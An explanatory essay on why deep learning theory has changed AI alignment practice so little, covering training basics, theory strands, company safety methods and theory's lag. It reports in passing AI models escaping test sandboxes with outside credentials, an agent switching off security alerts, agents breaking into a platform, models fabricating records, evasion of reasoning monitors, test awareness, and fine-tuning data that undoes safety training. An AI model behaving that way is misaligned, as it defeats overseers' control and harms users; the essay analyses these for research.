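# Why Deep Learning Theory Rarely Changes Alignment Practice

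## What do "deep learning theory" and "alignment practice" mean?

Deep learning theory is mathematical work that derives or predicts how neural networks train, what they learn and how well they perform on new data. Alignment practice is the day-to-day work of making AI models behave as their developers intend, through the training methods, tests, audits and release decisions that companies and outside safety researchers apply to real systems. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, theorists who are optimistic about the field, concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning, and alignment work is part of that practice. Although theory and alignment practice deal with the same systems, alignment practice appears to rely on theory much less than aircraft certification relies on aerodynamics. Researchers disagree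 about the reasons, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few basic ideas about training.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a function made of many simple steps chained together, some of them linear (multiply and add) and some not. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. Nobody sets them by hand. They start at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit, and gradient descent is the standard way of lowering it: compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then move every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols,

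θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A minimal example is a "network" with one parameter w that outputs w·x, trained on a single example that pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so a step with learning rate 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3, where the loss is zero. Large models are trained with refinements of this rule, applied to hundreds of billions of parameters at once. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. Training is still hard to understand because so many parts interact and because nobody knows how to describe the data simply.

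Developers want a network to generalize, which means performing well on data it was not trained on. Low training loss does not guarantee this, because a network that had merely memorized its examples would score perfectly on them and might be useless on anything else. Developers usually estimate generalization by testing the network on examples held back from training. These tend to resemble the training examples, but the data that users bring may not, a difference called distribution shift. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary tool for proving inequalities. The tool passes its test because the test problems reuse the forms and substitutions of the training problems, but it fails on cases of equality or zero denominators, which were rare in training. Much of the worry about alignment is that a model could similarly behave well in tests and badly in use.

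### Four strands of theory

Classical statistical learning theory asks when learning from a finite sample generalizes. It treats the training data and the new data as independent draws from one unknown source, and its characteristic product is the generalization bound, a proven upper limit on the gap between training error and error on new data from that same source. Schematically,

error on new data ≤ training error + penalty

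where the penalty grows with the variety of functions the model could represent and shrinks as examples accumulate. The classic bounds cover the worst case, which makes them strong guarantees where they are tight. They do not cover distribution shift, because the assumption of a single source rules it out from the start. Simon and colleagues credit the approach with clean guarantees for simple learning systems, and add that deep networks generalize better than it can guarantee or explain.

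Work on infinite-width limits idealizes a neural network by assuming that each layer contains infinitely many neurons (small units that each compute a weighted sum and pass it on), much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a real flask. There are two quite different limits, depending on how the size of the weights shrinks as width grows. In the "lazy" limit, the network's internal representations hardly change during training, although its outputs change a good deal. In the "rich" limit, the representations change too, which researchers call feature learning. The best-known practical product of this work is μP (maximal update parameterization), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one.

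Learning mechanics is a newer name for a broader programme. Simon and colleagues proposed it in April 2026 for a theory that would characterize "important properties and statistics" of training, hidden representations, final weights and performance. The name comes from physics. Just as a mechanics of gases predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule, a mechanics of learning would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss a model will reach, without accounting for each weight. The goal is accurate statements about the average case that experiments could refute, rather than the rigorous worst-case bounds sought in classical theory.

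They set seven aims for learning mechanics: it should be fundamental (starting from the rules of training), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble (clear about where it stops working). Under "useful" they list less trial and error in choosing training settings, predictive tools for designing datasets, and rigorous foundations for AI safety work. They describe the theory as emerging, and their evidence for it includes the infinite-width results, solvable toy models, regularities in measured performance, a growing understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across different networks. The strands therefore overlap, and a result about wide networks can also belong to learning mechanics.

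The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings give the same function. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes these singular models, "very roughly", as those whose map from parameters to functions is not one-to-one, and notes that they include neural networks of virtually any architecture. The one-parameter example above becomes singular if the output is changed to a·b·x, because every pair on the curve a·b = 3, such as 1 and 3 or 1.5 and 2, then fits perfectly.

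The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the effect of that redundancy. Around a solution, the volume of the region where the loss stays within a small amount ε of its minimum shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ as ε gets smaller. An ordinary two-parameter model has λ = 1, whereas the a·b model has λ = ½ along its curve, so a larger share of the nearby settings does almost equally well. Bayesian learning weighs all parameter settings according to how well they explain the data. With n examples and equal fit, the weight on a solution is roughly proportional to n to the power −λ. Given 10,000 examples, the solution with λ = ½ gets about a hundred times the weight of one with λ = 1, ignoring constants. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as Bayesian inference preferring simpler solutions, with λ as the measure of simplicity. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference,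 and how far the preference carries over is an open question. Proponents also hope for direct uses in safety.

### Where theory borders on other work

Much careful research on deep learning is not theory in this sense. Training fifty models of different sizes and finding that the loss falls along a smooth curve is an empirical discovery, while deriving the steepness of that curve from properties of the data before measuring it is theory. The distinction is less clear in practice, because theorists start from such curves, and Simon and colleagues list them as evidence for learning mechanics while admitting that no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings.

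The line between deep learning theory and interpretability is harder to draw and matters more. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal features and circuits by which a trained network produces its behaviour. A feature is, loosely, something the network represents, and a circuit is a group of components that computes with features. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement, with no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. But the fields overlap. The community that develops singular learning theory for neural networks grew out of mechanistic interpretability, and *The Loss Kernel* uses that theory to build a probe for looking inside models.

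If every interpretability method counts as theory, then theory has already reached the safety teams of the large AI companies, which use such methods. It seems more informative to define theory more narrowly, so that a method counts as theory when it relies on a derivation and as interpretability when it relies on inspecting a trained network. A probe based on a theorem about singular models is then both, and some credit for the probe's uses can go to the theorem.

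### Alignment practice in 2026

Most alignment work begins after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and further training rewards answers that the second model scores highly. A variant replaces the human judges with an AI model that works from written principles. The results depend heavily on which situations the training covers. According to research by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reposted by MarketNews, the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chat data without agentic tools, which let a model act by itself. Anthropic came to believe that misconduct in agentic settings came largely from the pre-trained model and that later training had not discouraged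 it enough.

Developers then test their trained models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that check, for instance, whether a model bypasses an explicit denial, conceals an obstacle that kept it from finishing a job, or carries out unauthorized requests from other agents. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a similar test by Anthropic, which placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

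That is a steep fall, but the new model also expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores appear more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often any one of them will misbehave.

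Fixed tests catch only failures that someone has thought of, so OpenAI also gives AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for misconduct, changing tasks and environments as they go. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. Other audits look inside the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. One was sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that a person may be able to name. Outside firms have begun similar work on the companies' premises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs.

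Monitoring continues through training and internal use. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment from step to step in reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It has also disclosed that an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Much monitoring consists of reading the text models produce while reasoning. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Levine notes that the researchers who investigated the break-in relied on such transcripts.

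Developers use all of this varied evidence to decide whether to release a model, but the final step is a judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic assesses the model against capability thresholds, which help determine the safeguards it needs, and concludes that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and confined it to a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners. Decisions may come earlier in future. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run continues on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The ideal is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those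 used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

### Three grades of transfer

Transfer happens when a theoretical result changes this practice, and some changes are deeper than others. The following examples are invented.

The mildest grade is adopting a concept. Suppose theorists prove that networks of a certain kind learn the parts of a task one at a time, simplest first. A safety team reads the proof and starts sorting a model's unwanted behaviors into those learned early and those learned late. The team uses these categories in its reports but runs the same tests as before.

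Adopting a tool goes further. Suppose a theorist derives a formula for how strongly each training example affects a given answer, and an audit team uses software based on it to choose which examples to check by hand. The team now does something it could not do before, even if none of its members could reproduce the derivation.

The deepest grade is a changed decision. Suppose a theory predicts, a tenth of the way through a training run, that the model will learn to hide failed steps before the run ends, and the company stops the run and replaces part of the data. This counts only if the company would otherwise have continued. If its ordinary monitoring had already given it enough reason to stop, the theory helped explain the problem but didn't change the decision.

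### Six proposed causes

If little transfer of any grade has taken place, there are six main possible reasons. Theory may arrive too late, after engineers have settled a question by trial and error and moved on to other models. It may lack a working account of generalization, which safety teams would most like to borrow. The models it can analyse may be too simple for its results to hold in frontier systems. It may mostly derive results that experiments have already shown, which is called retrodiction, and so give practitioners nothing to act on in advance. Theorists and safety teams may have different incentives, so that neither group has much reason to translate between them. And a theory of weights and losses may be at the wrong level to address safety questions, which concern things like honesty and intent.

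## How much has theory changed alignment practice so far?

The six causes are worth debating only if theory has in fact changed alignment practice very little. Nobody keeps a record of such changes. The nearest substitute is the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models. Developers use them to describe the methods a release depended on, and readers can usually trace where a method came from.

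### A sample of safety methods

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI gives its main findings for Astra in *Safety overview* (2026) and describes the tests behind them in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For its assessment of misalignment in Opus 5.5, Anthropic refers readers to its earlier *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic also used interpretability tools to review test transcripts from several models, including Opus 5.5.

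The table sorts the main methods by origin. "Experiment" means researchers tried something and found that it worked. "Engineering" means they adapted established practice from software, security or other safety-critical industries.

| Method | Use in the sample | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI teaches its models to reason and to follow safety policies | Mathematics of sequential decisions; experiments on language models |
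| Adversarial training | OpenAI trains Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red | Experiment |
| Behavioural tests | OpenAI tests for deception with a broken search tool and for restraint with a honeypot (a planted temptation) | Experiment |
| Simulated deployment | OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Engineering |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI reads Astra's chains of thought and measures how well it can evade the monitor | Experiment |
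| Isolation and encryption | OpenAI protects stored versions of Astra and can stop its workloads | Engineering |
| Request classifiers | Anthropic blocks risky cybersecurity requests, with a temporarily wider margin for Opus 5.5 | Engineering |
| Interpretability review | cheema describes Anthropic's scoring of internal states in test transcripts | Experiment, with some help from toy models |
| Structured risk argument | Anthropic builds its case on misalignment from eight numbered claims | Engineering |

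None of the nine methods comes mainly from deep learning theory, though several rely on other kinds of mathematics. Reinforcement learning, for example, draws heavily on Richard Bellman's work on sequential decisions in the 1950s and on later theorems about improving a policy in small steps. This theory covers how to choose actions, whatever kind of function chooses them, so it is not specific to neural networks.

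Adversarial training began with a surprising experimental result in 2013, when researchers found that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify an image. Later work described adversarial training as a contest in which an attacker picks the inputs that raise the loss most and a defender adjusts the weights to lower it. In OpenAI's version, the attacker is an AI agent. OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in third-party content, measured by attacking the model many times, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

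Classical learning theory more plausibly influenced how OpenAI checks for robustness. In OpenAI's fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. This is held-out testing, which learning theory justifies only when the training and test data come from the same source. A new attacker is a new source, so the theory does not cover the case that matters most here. On 9 September OpenAI added a related caution about its alignment tests, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

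Interpretability is the hardest method to classify. In the procedure that cheema describes, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for signs of a particular internal state. A score of 6 or more means that the tools connected the state to something the model chose to do. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap in the evidence, and cheema wants Anthropic to fill it by measurement and does not mention theory as an option.

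The final risk argument also depends more on experience than on theory. Anthropic claims that the models covered are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It cites its record on earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A theory that could forecast such changes would be valuable here. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold, though most of the resulting decisions are good.

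Two companies are a small sample, and some of the methods could be classified differently. But the newest documents do not suggest that the mix of methods has changed. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic drew on monitoring during training, transcript reviews, external testing and interpretability research as evidence for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again covers capability tests, threat modelling and safeguards.

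### A sceptic's verdict and the replies

The table fits what researchers report about their own field. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. LawrenceC, who reviewed their paper in *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), writes that the independent AI safety community, apart from perhaps three or four research groups, gave up long ago on a theory that would explain deep learning. Engineers who work on large language models told LawrenceC that academic learning mechanics had not been useful to them. The one notable exception in the review is the family of rules for scaling training settings, such as μP, but LawrenceC thinks engineers could have found those by experiment or with toy models.

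LawrenceC also argues in the review that learning mechanics, even if it succeeds, offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and so could not serve as a rigorous tool for safety auditing. This argument concerns what the theory sets out to describe, so it holds regardless of how useful the theory has been so far. Simon and colleagues would accept part of it, since they aim to describe aggregate quantities and leave particular mechanisms to interpretability. LawrenceC's judgement of the theory's usefulness so far is informal testimony, without a count of the engineers or a survey of the safety groups. LawrenceC still recommends that anyone serious about mechanistic interpretability at least skim the paper.

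One commenter replied that the state of deep learning theory is "fairly impressive", which makes its failure to connect with large language models informative. We would learn little from the failure of a crude theory. The commenter concludes that the complexity that matters probably lies in the data, and that researchers should build a theory of data. The physics of neurons is offered as a comparison, since most of a brain's complexity exists above the level of the single cell, but a good account of the cell shows how much could be inside it. A second comparison is to statistical physics, which distinguishes properties that nearly all materials share from those that depend on the details of a sample, such as resistance to fracture.

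LawrenceC answered that deep learning theory already had plenty of sophisticated machinery in 2016, when it was even less applicable, so sophistication alone deserves little credit. That year, researchers showed that ordinary networks could fit random labels, from which nothing generalizes. LawrenceC thinks this already proved that a theory of generalization must refer to what the network is learning. Simple work has also contributed more to practice than elaborate work. Toy models of how a network packs many features into few neurons led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one frontier laboratory uses in production. LawrenceC also asks why anyone should expect more from a theory of data if theory of the learning process has been no use in practice.

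The commenter's argument works only if theory describes the learning process at frontier scale well enough for theory's failure to rule that process out. Neither side showed that it does, and LawrenceC explicitly doubts it. LawrenceC remarks that a rock does not generalize however much data it gets, so the learner must matter too. The two hardly disagree about how much theory has carried over to practice, because the commenter, while defending the theory, takes as a premise that it does not connect to frontier models.

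Another commenter asked whether there will ever be a theory of biology, or a formal theory of psychology. The question has some force, because medicine uses biology every day even though biology has no single formal theory. Parts of a field can therefore be useful without a theory of the whole. In alignment, the best place to look for such a part is probably training-data attribution, which Simon and colleagues list among the practical methods that theory has motivated.

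### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but this is impractical with billions of examples. An influence function uses the trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate, and Koh and Liang introduced it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

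Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the probability that the model gives a certain answer. For a training example z, the estimated effect of removing it is

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples, ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on z, ∇f is the slope of f, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. All of these take their values at the trained weights.

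At the end of successful training, the training examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. Removing z leaves a small imbalance, ∇L(z)/n. Multiplying this imbalance by H⁻¹ gives the resulting change in the weights, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. Multiplying that change by ∇f gives the change in the quantity of interest.

The one-parameter model w·x shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose it has 100 training examples, all with the input 1, and the average answer is 3. Minimizing squared error then gives w = 3. If one example has the answer 8, the slope of its loss is 2(3 − 8) = −10 and the curvature H is 2, so the formula estimates that removing it changes w by (1/100) × (1/2) × (−10) = −0.05. Refitting the model on the other 99 examples changes w by −0.0505.

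Large networks violate the assumptions behind this calculation. The Hessian H has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so it is too large to store or invert. Training usually stops before the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, and flat directions in the loss mean that H may have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with simpler approximations, and the result no longer reliably predicts what full retraining would do.

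Kernel theory suggested another way through. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed the "lazy" infinite-width limit, where a network behaves throughout training like a linear model whose inputs are the slopes of the network's own output. The kernel in question is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is the network's output, and K measures how strongly a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. If two examples have perpendicular gradients, training on one doesn't change the output for the other. For linear models, statisticians already had influence formulas that were accurate and quick to compute.

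*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) based its method on this theory. It treats a trained network as if it were linear around its final weights, compresses the slopes by random projection, applies the known formula for a simple classifier and averages over several trained networks. Real networks are not in the lazy limit, so the theorem does not guarantee that this works. The grounds for trusting the method come from experiments that retrained models on random subsets of the data and compared the results with its predictions.

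Safety researchers have used attribution in practice. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues (2023), many of them at Anthropic, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Among other things, they investigated why a model would say that it does not want its operators to shut it down. The most influential training passages for this kind of role-playing tended to describe or illustrate similar behaviour. The team read this as evidence of imitation and found no sign of sophisticated planning. In larger models, the influential passages resembled the output more in theme than in exact wording. These results come from pre-trained models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

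*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) looks for harmless-looking examples that undo a model's safety training. It compares the gradients and internal representations of harmless examples with those of harmful ones and selects the closest matches. After further training on 100 of these, a chat model complied with more than 70% of the harmful requests tested, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen examples. A developer could use the same comparison to screen a dataset before training.

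Both studies adopt a tool, which is the middle grade of transfer, but neither reports that a developer changed a release or halted a training run because of an influence score. How much credit deep learning theory deserves is also debatable. The original formula comes from general statistics. The kernel contribution does come from deep learning theory, but it shaped later methods such as TRAK more than it shaped the study at Anthropic.

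### Two gaps

These examples reflect two shortfalls. Theory has had little effect on deep learning in general, including work to make models more capable, and it may have had even less on alignment. Simon and colleagues, who advocate for theory, write that it has already begun to help with practical engineering, and they cite scaling laws that guide the use of computing power, the transfer of training settings from small models to large ones, and new optimizers. On safety, they write only that theory could help, by identifying the variables regulators need to describe a model and by supporting interpretability.

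A cause that limits theory's influence on deep learning practice in general cannot by itself explain why theory has influenced alignment even less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theory contributed to 10 of every 100 methods used to build capable models but only 2 of every 100 used to align them. If theory's simplifications are equally unrealistic for both purposes, that may explain why the first number is 10 rather than 50, but we would then expect about 10 for alignment too. Explaining the drop from 10 to 2 requires a cause that affects alignment more than other work.

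Theory often arrives late, explains generalization poorly, relies on unrealistic models and explains results only after the fact. These problems seem to limit its influence on deep learning practice in general, so the incentives of safety teams and the level at which people pose safety questions are better candidates for explaining why it has influenced alignment even less. A general problem can still contribute to that gap when it combines with something particular to alignment. For example, if alignment methods change faster than other methods, a late theory will miss more of them, but the difference is then due to the speed of change.

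The additional gap is less certain than the general one. The nine methods in the table are not enough to establish it without a matching list for pre-training, and alignment practice is young, so it may have started borrowing from theory later. There is also some evidence against the additional gap, since a few safety-minded groups develop tools based on singular learning theory, and most engineers have never used these tools.

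### Influence that leaves no record

A list of methods can also miss the ways theory influences practice through people. An engineer who once studied learning theory may distrust a test set that resembles the training data too closely, and the test they design as a result won't cite the theory. Theory can also influence practice through intuition. The commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that coarse theoretical results are still illuminating because they confirm researchers' mental pictures of what a network must be doing, such as trading signal against noise. Theory's vocabulary also spreads easily. When OpenAI asks how well robustness "generalizes" to an attacker held out of training, it uses a concept that learning theorists made precise decades ago.

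Influence of this kind would count as adopting a concept, the mildest grade of transfer. It could be common, but it is easy to overstate. Engineers also had practical reasons to hold back test data, and a team may cite a theorem for a method it had already chosen because it worked. Written records rarely show what the team would have done without the theory. Interviews about particular decisions would be better evidence, although people often misjudge where their ideas came from.

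## Does theory arrive too late to matter?

Deep learning engineers can adopt a method within months of its first good result, while theorists usually need years to work out why it succeeds. By then, the engineers may have moved on. If that happens regularly, theory changes little in alignment practice because its results describe models that safety teams no longer work with. But the lag probably does less damage than its length suggests, because theorists mostly study the rules of training, which change far more slowly than what models can do.

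### How long theory has lagged

The table lists five cases, giving the date each method or behaviour became prominent, then the date of the first theory to explain a substantial part of it.

| Method or behaviour | Prominent | First serious theory | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with more parameters than training examples | 2012 | 2018 | 6 years |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | 2018 | 3 years |
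| In-context learning | 2020 | 2021 | 1 year |
| Induction heads | 2021 | 2023 | 2 years |
| RLHF for language models | 2022 | 2023 | 1 year |

The theory explaining batch normalization is a clear example of good theory that came too late. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread across each small batch of training examples. Its inventors believed that it helped by keeping each layer's inputs stable during training. In 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this by adding noise that made the inputs unstable again, and the networks still trained well. They argued, with supporting theorems, that the method works by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had appeared in 2017 with a different kind of normalization, so the new explanation was for a component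 that these models do not use.

Theorists took longer to analyze very large networks. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. The 2018 kernel analysis by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler led to proofs that gradient descent can fit networks of this kind.

The more recent lags are shorter. GPT-3 made in-context learning famous in 2020 by learning tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A year later, Xie and colleagues showed how this ability could arise from ordinary text prediction. If every training document has a hidden topic, a good predictor must infer that topic, and it can infer a task from the examples in a prompt in much the same way. Induction heads are circuits that continue repeated patterns. After reading "Ms Novak" once, for example, a model with these circuits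 predicts "Novak" after the next "Ms". Simon and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 on how these circuits form, and mathematical accounts from 2023 onwards. For RLHF, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, in a simplified setting, maximizing a reward learned from human comparisons can produce poor choices, and that lowering the estimated reward of options with little data helps.

The average lag is 2.6 years, but five hand-picked cases cannot establish a trend, and the dates are open to argument. If one counts experiments with video games and simulated robots, RLHF goes back to 2017 and its lag becomes six years. Peter Bartlett showed in 1998 that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number, so theory was arguably fourteen years ahead of AlexNet.

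### Nine doublings

How much a lag matters depends on how much changes in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on the earlier plot, and that the update showed some capabilities still growing exponentially.

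At one doubling every four months, a three-year lag, like that of batch normalization, allows nine doublings, which multiply task length by 2⁹ = 512. If the best models could do one-minute tasks when a theorist started work, they would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours by the time the theory was ready. A one-year lag allows three doublings, only an eightfold increase.

The 512-fold figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Over three years, though, a 10% error in the doubling time could put the increase anywhere from 290-fold to roughly 1,000-fold. A 512-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean that the model is 512 times better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,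 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Benchmarks also favour tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are much shorter and grow much more slowly. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

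### What goes out of date

A late theory is not necessarily obsolete. Time horizons measure what models can do, while most deep learning theory concerns how they train. Developers still build language models on the transformer, introduced in 2017, and train them with Adam, a 2014 refinement of gradient descent, or newer alternatives such as Muon. Simon and colleagues list as an open question why Adam and Muon consistently beat simpler methods on large language models. Engineers could still use an answer, even though it would come about twelve years after Adam was introduced.

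μP is a case where this has already happened. Engineers had been choosing learning rates for transformers by trial and error for several years before theorists worked out how the best rate should change with width. The rule remained useful because engineers went on building wide transformers.

*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), by the machine learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, gives one reason for this stability. Practitioners adjust their network designs until the usual optimizers can fit them, so the designs in use suit those optimizers. An optimizer that reduces training error faster can then do worse on new data. Replacing one part of the system may therefore require replacing others, so the old parts stay in use longer and theorists have more time to study them.

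Alignment gets some of the benefit of deep learning theory. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that alignment methods are standard deep learning methods applied to different data. For example, reinforcement learning is used both to train models to reason, with automatically checked answers to math problems, and to train them on human preferences (RLHF). A theory of the shared training process would cover both uses. But the data change with every model, and so do the resulting abilities. A safety result that assumed models could not recognize a test would have become less reliable between 2023 and 2026, even if its account of gradient descent was correct.

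### The alchemy dispute

Researchers were arguing about theory lagging behind practice well before language models became products. In December 2017, Rahimi and Recht received a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an earlier paper on kernel methods. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains the charge as meaning that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well in practice but that people understood very poorly.

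In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory of them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. His explanation was that theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. If he is right, theory will be late for almost every complicated new method, and better organization of the field would not change that.

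LeCun thought that waiting for theory could also do harm. Researchers wanted a guarantee that training a neural network would converge, and nobody could give one. He argued that this was why the field neglected neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared this to looking for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

The dispute was narrower than it sounded. In their addendum, Rahimi and Recht explained that they used "rigour" mainly to mean better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down. They accepted "because it worked" as a justification only as a last resort. Rahimi had also meant to say that batch normalization works "amazingly well in practice", but left the line out because of stage fright.

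LeCun wanted more theory. In his abstract in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), the agenda of a workshop on the alchemy question, he described trial and error as legitimate but inefficient and called for an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning. He also warned that general theories have limited practical implications. This warning matters more for alignment than the dispute over alchemy, because a theory with few practical implications would change little even if it arrived on time.

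### Does the steam engine support patience or alarm?

Like LeCun, Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine. Engineers built it first, and their success prompted a theory that explained much more than engines. Aeroplanes likewise helped motivate aerodynamics, which then made better aircraft possible. On this account, theory normally comes after the technology and is still worth having.

Hoogland draws a more worrying lesson from the same history. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Hoogland says it also called for long-term research, and that the theory took at least two decades to follow. He compares safety valves to the guardrails on AI models, and pressure tests to tests for dangerous capabilities. He expects that such tests will eventually not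 be enough.

The history only partly supports his view. The committee drew its practical remedies from experience with boilers and did not need thermodynamics. Clausius and Kelvin had set out the laws of thermodynamics by 1851, but boilers kept exploding. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,100 people died. Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get from heat, but it does not explain when a boiler's metal will fail, which is what causes an explosion. Much of the improvement in boiler safety came from inspection, insurance and construction codes.

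The steam engine shows that people will use a powerful machine for generations without a theory of it, and will learn from accidents. They could learn this way because an exploding boiler killed only the people nearby, and others could then build a better one. Patience about AI is reasonable if its failures also stay local, but we can't tell from the history of steam whether they will.

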